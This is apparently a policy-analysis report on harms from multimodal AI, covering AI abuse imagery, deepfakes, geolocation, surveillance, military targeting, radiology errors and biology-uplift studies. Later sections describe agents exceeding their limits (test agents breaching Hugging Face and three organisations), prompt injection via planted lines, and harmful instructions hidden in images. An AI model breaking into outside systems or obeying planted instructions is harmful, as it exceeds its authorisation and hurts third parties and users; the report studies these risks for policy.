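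Video changed more abruptly. Analysts found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). The five-figure percentage increase mostly reflects how few videos there were in 2024. The absolute number is more informative because it shows that within about a year offenders went from rarely making realistic video to making it routinely.

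The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. If the yearly counts are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 and then more than recovered. Comparing 2026 with 2025 alone therefore makes the trend look steadier than it was.

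AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. The true share may be higher, because this figure counts only the AI images that analysts found and recognised. Analysts used to pick out generated images by their glossy, airbrushed look. In 2025 they began to see many that were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs, so some of the other 99% may also be generated. Investigators who cannot tell the difference may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist instead of a real one.

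American figures need even more care. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports from US technology companies, logged about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it was gathering to train models. Those reports provide almost no information about how many abuse images people made with AI, so the jump in the total is not evidence of a similar jump in production.

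### Political deception

Elections have drawn the loudest warnings, but the evidence of harm is weakest there. People do make election fakes. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win with about 63% of the vote.

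It is unclear whether such fakes change election results. The usual example is Slovakia, where a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing how to rig the 2023 election spread two days before the vote. His party came second, about five points behind, and some commentators called it the first election decided by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that this explanation overlooks other factors, including politicians who spread disinformation themselves and years of distrust in institutions. The result alone cannot settle the dispute, because no one knows how people would have voted without the recording.

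*AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, identified 16 viral pieces of AI disinformation or deepfakes in that year's British general election and 11 in the European and French elections, but found no sign that they had altered the results. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) and found no intent to deceive in half of them, including some that translated a candidate's own speech. They thought most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

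Experiments have found something similar. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, showed Americans a fabricated scandal in several formats. Nearly half believed the deepfake video, but just as many believed the same story as a text headline or an audio clip. This suggests that video has no special power to deceive, though it gives no reason to worry less about false stories.

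A politician can also exploit the existence of deepfakes by dismissing a true story as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). False denials won back some support when people read about the scandal, but largely failed when they saw it on video. The experiments ran before people could make convincing fake videos on their phones, and voters may now be more willing to believe such denials.

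None of this shows that elections are safe. A small effect could decide a close election, and surveys and case counts would probably miss it. Generators have also improved a good deal since 2024. At present, though, fraud and sexual abuse provide much stronger grounds than elections do for restricting image, voice and video models.

### Finding a place from a photograph

Interpretation is harder to judge, partly because the same act is often useful. Journalists locate war footage to check whether an attack happened where someone claims it did. They look at road markings, roof tiles, vegetation and the angle of shadows, and one picture can take an experienced investigator a day. A model that reads images can try the same thing in minutes for a user with no experience. A stalker can use it to try to find where a selfie was taken.

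Models are good at working out where a photograph was taken. In *PIGEON* (2024), Haas, Skreta and colleagues at Stanford described a specialised system that placed over 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the correct location, anywhere in the world. General models have since gained this ability without being built for it. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues tested 11 of them on 500 photographs of the kind people post online, and the models consistently outperformed people without special training. In an earlier version of the study, which used 50 photographs, OpenAI's o3 came within a mile of the correct location 60% of the time, which is close enough to identify someone's neighbourhood but usually not their address.

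Models have improved unevenly at identifying where a photograph was taken. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public information, tested 20 models on the same 25 photographs in *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025). Only OpenAI's newest reasoning models did better than Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool. When the group repeated the test two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse than its predecessors and a Google search product did best. Today's models are more capable in most respects, so the 2025 scores are best read as a minimum, but each new release is not necessarily better at this task.

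There is much less proof that people have hurt anyone by using this ability. The clearest evidence of intent concerns GeoSpy, a location tool that its maker, Graylark, marketed to the police. In January 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that members of the public had been using it for months, and that some had asked for help finding particular women. Graylark closed public access after the reporters contacted it, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers.

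### Identifying faces and watching cameras

A system that can interpret pictures still needs a collection of named faces to identify a stranger, and general models do not come with one. They may have learned the faces of celebrities, but their developers train them to refuse most requests to name a person. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its first widely released image-reading model refused over 98% of such requests.

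Specialised companies own the photograph collections used for face searches. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces, had gathered more than 30 billion photographs from the internet by the time the Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Other face-search sites are open to anyone who pays. After a search finds a match, a multimodal model can, for example, read the pages where the face appears and summarise who the person is. Two Harvard students showed this in 2024 with a pair of smart glasses that brought up the names, and sometimes the home addresses, of strangers on the street. They built the system to warn people and did not release the code. A rule that restricted general models but not face-search companies would have stopped only the reading and summarising that followed a match.

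The general model contributes more with video. Governments and shops have installed far more cameras than people can watch, and Stanley (2019) argued in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, an American Civil Liberties Union report, that this shortage of watchers had long protected the public. Older software could look only for what its makers had prepared it to find, such as number plates. A multimodal model lets the operator type a description in ordinary words, so the same system can search for a lost child in a yellow coat or for everyone carrying a placard.

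Using a model to watch a camera feed all day could become cheap, even without a frontier model. By a rough calculation, a camera produces about 17 million vectors a day at one frame a second and 196 vectors a frame. If a developer charges for each vector as one input token, Meta's Muse Ember, which isn't a frontier model, would process a day of video for about $1.70, at $0.10 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $135 if it were fed the same frames as still pictures. Real systems would cost less because they would skip the hours when nothing moves.

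Low-cost automated surveillance can still be inaccurate. When Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it reported a score of 84.8% on Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about 900 videos. That was a strong result for the time, but the questions test general understanding, not the ability to find a rare event. If a later system wrongly flagged only one traveller in a thousand, it would still send guards after 100 innocent people a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers. Such errors may not deter a government that mainly wants to frighten protesters.

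Developers' reports of banned accounts show that some customers have such aims. In February 2025 OpenAI described a group, apparently in China, that had used ChatGPT to edit code and write sales material for a tool to monitor social media. The group claimed that the tool sent reports of protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. It also used ChatGPT to translate and analyse screenshots, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights. The monitoring tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so OpenAI's ban could not stop the group from running it. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, including some whose users had asked for proposals for large-scale monitoring.

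Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered multimodal AI tools for romance scams. Its operator advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. Claude produces only text, so it wrote the messages, and any generated pictures must have come from another model.

Such reports are useful but skewed. Companies choose which cases to publish, cannot see how people use downloaded models, and can report only the attempts that someone noticed. In its October report, OpenAI estimated that people ask ChatGPT whether something is a scam up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. That is encouraging, though a single scammer's request may produce a message for thousands of people.

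### Satellite images, targets and commercial models

Armies have long employed people to study aerial photographs, but satellites and drones now take more pictures than any staff can examine. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to have software find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. By 2024, about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the targeting work of about 2,000 staff in the Iraq war, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University.

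Maven was fast but less accurate than soldiers in the same corps. The soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, Bloomberg reported in February 2024, and Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. *GEOBench-VLM* (2025), by Danish, Munir and colleagues, tested a range of general multimodal models on multiple-choice questions about satellite and aerial images. The best scored only 41.7%, roughly double what guessing would produce. Newer models would probably do better, but an army that can tolerate mistakes, or does not count dead civilians as mistakes, may use models before they improve.

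Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) built a broader argument on this ground in *Mind the Gap*. They contend that governments have concentrated on whether models might someday help to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected what armies do with AI already. Their subject is known in military jargon as ISTAR, for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. The argument goes roughly like this:

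1. Developers train commercial foundation models on huge amounts of data from the internet, including personal information about ordinary people.
2. Systems that select people as targets depend on personal information, so these models can contribute to surveillance and targeting.
3. No available safeguard reliably prevents that contribution, and the models are on sale or free to download around the world, so hostile states and armed groups can get the capability too.
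4. An army that builds on a commercial model also inherits its weaknesses, for example if an enemy has planted misleading material in the training data.
5. Governments may therefore need to keep military systems, and personal data, separate from commercial foundation models.

If they are right, two popular policies are insufficient. A compute threshold covers the largest models, but a much smaller one may be enough to sort photographs or telephone records. Controls on the release of weights do not cover the personal data that the models learned from. Their examples include Israel's use of AI in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as aids for analysts. Lavender reportedly relied more on records about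 people and their contacts than on pictures, and there is no public evidence that it was built on a commercial foundation model. The case supports step 2 by showing what targeting by personal data can lead to, but it does not support step 3.

There are other reasons to doubt the case for separation. Maven is older than ChatGPT, and a state that wants to find tanks in satellite pictures can train a specialised model, which may work better than a general-purpose one. Separation would also deprive armies of the strongest available models, while their opponents might keep using them. And some military uses are legitimate, such as using more accurate image analysis to spare civilians. But that benefit depends on commanders using the accuracy to be more careful, and an army that can identify targets a hundred times faster may strike more of them.

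Later events have supported the claim about proliferation better than the claim about personal data. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use but did not prevent this. ChatBIT handled text, however, and nobody has shown that it was ever deployed. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after the attack of October 2023, including to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. This use of AI to interpret sound has received much less attention than its use to interpret images.

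Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, draw on Khlaaf and her co-authors but put the weight on institutions. Military use follows from decisions that somebody makes, in their account, such as whether a university takes defence money or which licence a laboratory attaches to a model. They want universities, funders and others to have a protected right to veto the transfer or deployment of research when there is a credible risk of weaponisation, with affected communities among those who decide. They back this with a small mathematical model. If n organisations share responsibility and each coordinates with the next with probability α, the enforceable fraction of responsibility is

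ρ = α^(n−1) / n

With six organisations and α at 0.95, ρ is about 13%. The paper sets ρ to 100% when there is a veto. The formula fairly describes how responsibility gets lost in a long chain, but the paper assumes the benefit of the veto rather than deriving it. A veto would also come too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

Companies that run models on their own servers can refuse some uses, and two have done so. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's Defence Ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls on Microsoft's servers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain,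 and Anthropic went to court.

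## Unintended harm from multimodal systems

The other half of premise 1 concerns harm that neither the user nor the developer wanted, such as a model misreading a hospital's X-rays. This can happen even if the developer bans fraudsters and refuses to work for armies. Medical imaging provides the best evidence about misreading, because researchers can often check a model's answer against a more detailed scan.

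### Answers that don't depend on the picture

A model can report something that isn't in an image, which researchers call a hallucination, or miss something that is. According to the review *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, either error can arise when the model interprets the image or when it writes the text. For example, a faint shadow may disappear when the software shrinks an X-ray, or the model may add a phrase simply because radiologists often write it.

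A multimodal model can describe things that are not in an image because its answer also depends on the question, which alone can make some answers likely. For example, people who ask about a photograph of a mole are often worried about skin cancer, and the model's training text reflects that.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images, and counted how often a model described one anyway without expressing doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so more than 60% of the time on average. They invented car number plates and medical diagnoses. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered answers that reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanoma were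 among the most common diagnoses.

A failed upload could send a healthy person to hospital if the model diagnoses an image it never received. Software can prevent this by checking that the file has arrived, but it is harder to detect when a model receives a picture and makes little use of it. On six standard tests of image and video understanding, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the pictures or videos. A small text-only model trained on questions from a chest X-ray test beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same test, without seeing any X-rays. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

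Models are improving unevenly. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* compares models from late 2025 on Japan's specialist exam for radiologists. GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better with the images than without them, and the Claude models gained only a little, while Gemini 3 Pro made more use of the images. In the same group's earlier tests, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 scored 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scored 70%. Later models may do better, but some of the improvement comes from greater medical knowledge rather than better interpretation of images.

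### Chest X-rays in a Seoul emergency department

Exams don't show how a model would perform on ordinary patients. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or chest and breathing symptoms. All had a chest X-ray and a more detailed CT scan on the same day. Five models built for medical images, none of them a frontier model, wrote reports from the X-rays alone. Three chest radiologists rated these reports and the hospital's original ones, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of ratings in each category.

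| Source of report | Serious miss | Usable with minor edits at most | Content that one X-ray cannot supply | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

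A serious miss is one the rater considered both unacceptable and clinically significant. The fourth column is the study's measure of hallucination. It includes content such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the model never received, but excludes some false findings, such as a wrongly reported collapsed lung.

One patient, a 26-year-old man with chest pain, had a large collapsed lung. Lingshu's report did not mention it. MedVersa described it correctly but invented a statement about communication with a physician, so a nurse might assume that someone had already alerted the doctor. Raters scored both models' writing as clearer than the radiologists', so clear writing was not a sign of accuracy.

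AIRead made serious misses less than half as often as the radiologists. There are reasons for caution. One of the study's authors works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. A national doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload for part of the period, which may have made their reports worse. But some of them may have seen the CT scan before finishing their reports, which would have made the reports better.

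AIRead also raised more false alarms than the radiologists for some conditions. It identified 65 of the 75 enlarged hearts that the CT scans showed, while the radiologists' reports mentioned only 16. But it reported an enlarged heart in 89 of the 403 patients who didn't have one, compared with seven for the radiologists. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on how the hospital follows up. Checking the X-ray again takes little effort, but unnecessary scans and treatment can harm patients.

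General-purpose models have done much worse in tests of this kind, although most of the results concern older models. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 images that radiologists had chosen because they clearly showed the problem. The models, tested between December 2024 and March 2025, gave the right diagnosis 17.3% of the time. In 74.4% of answers they invented a finding or mistook the type of scan or part of the body. Adding the patient's age, sex and symptoms raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%, but the models often relied on those details more than on the image. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of 50 difficult cases, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%.

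Results for specialised models range from very poor to nearly as good as a radiologist's. *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a test of six small or older models, some of them medical. None was told to look for nodules, and they found between one and 42 of the 154 present. By contrast, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large study in which raters identified missed findings in 18.5% of their readings of AI reports and 17.8% of their readings of radiologists' reports.

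Because these results differ so widely, a hospital learns little about whether to use a model from knowing that it is multimodal. The studies also measure only errors. Lim and colleagues did not follow what happened to patients, so these figures cannot be used to work out how many people have been harmed by misread scans. Still, a patient could die if an emergency doctor relied on a report that omitted a collapsed lung, so the evidence supports the claim that these models can cause serious unintended harm.

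A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted report may catch an error before it causes harm. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the researcher Dr Hong argues that models can help draft reports but aren't ready to sign them. How safe this is depends on how carefully the doctor checks the draft. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, among the risks of using these models for diagnosis. A patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot at home may have no doctor to check the answer.

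### Safeguards that vary with the kind of data

Developers train a model to refuse or warn by giving it examples. If most of the examples are text, the training may carry over poorly to pictures and sound. If someone types that they are about to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, the model will probably warn them about toxic gas. If they instead upload a photograph of the two bottles and ask how much of each to put in the bucket, the model has to read the labels and recognise the danger before it can warn them. Similarly, a separate filter that checks only typed words will miss the same words in a photograph or a recording.

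In 2025 a security company tested several multimodal models by hiding harmful instructions in image files. Some models gave dangerous answers many times more often than others of comparable ability. This is good evidence that developers protect their models unequally, though a company that sells security has an interest in alarming results. It is weaker evidence that any one model is less safe with images than with text, because the test compared different models rather than the two kinds of input. The models tested are also now old.

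Someone who hides instructions in a picture to get help with a weapon is misusing the model. But uneven safeguards can also hurt people who mean no harm, like the person with the two bottles, and can block legitimate work. In the study by von der Stück and colleagues, two services refused to interpret one of the CT images, with or without the patient's details.

Testing takes more work when safeguards are uneven. A model that accepts text, images, audio and video can receive them in 15 combinations, and a developer that tests only typed requests has covered one. Testing each kind of data separately isn't enough either, because a picture and a sentence that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

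### Systems that act on what they see

Some multimodal models operate software for the user. The system takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, the software carries out the action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. If the model misreads an image, the error leads to an action instead of a sentence that someone can check. For example, a model that misreads a decimal point on an invoice may pay a supplier ten times too much.

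Small error rates add up over a long task. If a system performs each step correctly with probability p, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability

P = p^n

If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, it has only about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. This calculation is too pessimistic for many tasks, because real systems can notice and undo some of their mistakes. It is more relevant to actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

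People other than the user can mislead a multimodal system. A web page or scanned letter may contain a line telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's messages, and the model may treat that line as an instruction. The person who planted the line has then misused the model through an honest customer's account, so checking the customer's identity would not have prevented this.

A system can also exceed its instructions without anyone misleading it. In 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems during tests or training. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic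 disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The agents in these cases worked through code and network connections, so a text-only model with the same skills could have done the same. The incidents support the claim that frontier models in general can cause serious unintended harm, but they are no reason to single out models that process images or sound.

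### Which remedy fits

A careful hospital would pass vetting, so most of these errors need another remedy. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that a model's use determines which of its risks matter. In their example, a false summary may be unimportant for a film review but serious for a legal contract. Similarly, a model that misses one collapsed lung in five might be acceptable for student practice but not as the only reader of X-rays on a night shift. This is a reason to regulate the medical product and its use, in addition to any rules for the underlying model.

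WHO's guidance mostly takes this approach. It is non-binding advice to governments and covers both text-only language models and those that accept images. It recommends that a regulator assess and approve models intended for health care, and that companies have to prove that a medical device performs as advertised. In 2021, WHO had already called for evidence from randomised trials, not just comparisons with existing data. The Seoul study, which used old X-rays, would not meet that standard. Once models are released, the guidance recommends independent audits of those in large-scale use, with separate results for groups such as older or disabled patients, and training to help medical staff avoid automation bias.

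Medical device rules leave a gap when patients use general chatbots. In its guidance, WHO quotes a regulator's view that a general-purpose model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A company could therefore sell a chatbot that interprets X-rays on request and avoid the rules by not advertising that it can do so. WHO also cites a view that chatbots giving medical advice probably do count as devices under EU and US standards, so the boundary is unclear. Consumer protection law could cover some of the remaining cases.

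Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, gives companies a reason to prevent errors that regulators miss. But an injured patient may struggle to show who was at fault, because the hospital can blame the developer's training data and the developer can blame how the hospital used the model. WHO suggests that governments could presume the model caused the harm, which would make the patient's claim easier to prove. They could also impose strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless. WHO recognises that this might discourage hospitals from using better models, and mentions compensation funds that pay victims without assigning blame.

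Supporters of access restriction can reasonably reply that, even if vetting can't identify the customers who will suffer from an error, limiting early access reduces the number of people exposed while developers look for faults. Suppose a fault harms one patient in every 10,000 readings. About two patients would be harmed if a few hospitals made 20,000 readings before anyone discovered it, compared with about 1,000 if the model were on general release and made ten million. Following similar reasoning, WHO recommends that hospitals use unapproved models for clinical decisions only in authorised trials, and says governments may also allow supervised tests in real clinics.

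The same arithmetic shows the limits of a small trial. If a fault harms one patient in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 readings will harm nobody, so the trial may not reveal the problem. Early users may also be specialists who catch errors that a busy general hospital would miss. Limited access therefore works best when it expands in stages and someone checks for faults at each one. Unlike permanent vetted access, it ends once the product has proved safe enough for its intended use.

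Limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because it happened during the developer's own testing. The appropriate remedy there is to isolate the agents from outside systems and stop the test if they reach one.

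## What a model adds to what people could already do

According to premise 2, multimodal models add materially to what people could already do. That claim is easy to judge at the extremes. A chatbot that explains how influenza spreads adds nothing to what a library offers, while a nudify app gives a teenager an ability that used to take practice and skill. The claim is much harder to judge for models that might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. The best studies of those dangers deal mainly with text and code, and only a little with images.

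### Added compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond other available means, and anyone who estimates it has to choose which means to compare the model with. The same model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, less compared with the hosted models already on sale, and none compared with an open-weight model that people downloaded last year.

The choice of baseline can determine a model's risk rating. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters and rates its effect on the dangers of biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It rates the effect on all four as "Limited", which means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. That comparison is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because someone who can't get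 Beam can download a rival.

Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the release before, the chance would have risen by 63%, yet every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. A government should therefore compare new models with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with a search engine alone, as well as with earlier releases.

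### Six steps for one kind of fraud

Many arguments about misuse skip the comparison altogether. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for making it, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. They had open-weight models in mind, but the steps also suit hosted ones. Here they are for a phone call in which a fraudster imitates a relative in trouble:

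1. **Identify the threat.** A small gang clones a voice from a social media clip, phones the speaker's parents and asks for money for an emergency.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Fraudsters can pose as relatives without any AI, by crying, whispering or blaming a bad line. An analyst needs to know how often such calls succeed, and totals of recent losses cannot show that.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Parents can hang up and ring their child's own number. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and the police can pursue the gang.
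4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The most useful evidence would compare how often calls succeed with and without a cloned voice. Listening experiments show that people often accept a clone as real, but nobody in them was deciding whether to send money.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** A family can agree on a code word at no cost, and it works equally well against a human mimic. It only helps families who have heard of the idea.
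6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that gangs lack convincing voices. If what they mostly lack is a safe way to move stolen money, cloning matters less.

Voice cloning probably adds something, since it removes the need for a talented mimic, but these facts don't show how much. Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found similar gaps in six. One of these, a 2019 study on voice cloning, described the threat clearly but made little direct comparison with other technologies that criminals could use. A study with such gaps may still be right about the danger, but it cannot show by itself that models increase it.

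The researchers also assessed two examples themselves. They judged that open-weight image generators added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images. People had long made such images with photo editors, but someone could now fine-tune a generator on pictures of a particular woman and share it with others who had no skill. The researchers judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and the researchers knew of no one who had successfully used an open-weight model for this.

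The second verdict looks weaker now. It depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Kapoor and colleagues stated that assumption explicitly, as their sixth step requires, so readers can see which part of the analysis needs revising.

The framework's designers acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

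### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula combines the main quantities:

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

The harm a model adds is N(p₁ − p₀)H, where N is the number of attempts, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the average harm of a success. As an example with invented numbers, suppose gangs make 100,000 scam calls a year, cloned voices raise the success rate from 0.5% to 0.8%, and each success costs the victim £2,000. The added harm is 100,000 × 0.003 × £2,000, or £600,000 a year.

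This version of the formula holds the number of attempts constant. A model that can also hold the conversation might let the same gangs make 300,000 calls. Total losses would then rise from £1 million to £4.8 million, mostly because of the extra calls rather than the better voice. A researcher who tested only how convincing the voice was would miss the effect of the extra calls.

Nobody can measure p₀ or p₁ directly for biological weapons, because successful attacks are extremely rare and no researcher could ask volunteers to attempt one. Researchers have used two substitutes: written questions about laboratory problems, and laboratory work with harmless materials.

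### Models that outscore virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to solve practical problems in experiments with viruses. A question might show a picture of an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what could explain it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the test in 2025. The first version had 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

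Experts averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, even with internet access, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered.

These scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 90% correctly would score about 53%. The experts therefore knew a good deal, and the gap between them and the best models is narrower than it looks from the scores.

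A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Reflection AI ran only the 107 that don't, on Beam and 12 other open models. The table shows some of the results next to the original ones.

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 2025 version | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 version | 43.8% |
| Expert virologists | 2026 version, text only | 21.1% |
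| Kimi K3 | 2026 version, text only | 50.5% |
| Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 version, text only | 52% |
| Inkling 1T | 2026 version, text only | 55.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 version, text only | 56.4% |

The two versions contain different questions, so the scores don't measure progress exactly, but they show that models anyone can download now answer such questions much better than experts do. They provide no evidence about how well those models interpret a picture of a failed experiment. The results also exclude the flagship models hosted by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

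Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. The virology test was an exception at the time, and the latest scores on it leave room for improvement, so it can still distinguish better models from worse ones. But it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would show only that a model has knowledge relevant to misuse.

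Testing a model alone also can't show how much it would help a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no experience of complex biology a set of computer-based problems, including questions from the virology test. Some participants could use several models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

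The effect is large, although only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the best available answers. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

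The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Staff supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but the participants had to work out the method without instructions and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

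The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The group with models also did better on most of the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked across the tasks.

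Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

The interval includes 1, so the language models may have made no difference. They may also have reduced success by about a quarter, or doubled it. A fivefold or tenfold improvement is very unlikely, at least for beginners doing similar tasks with similar models. The researchers put the probability of some improvement at 85.5%. But they chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

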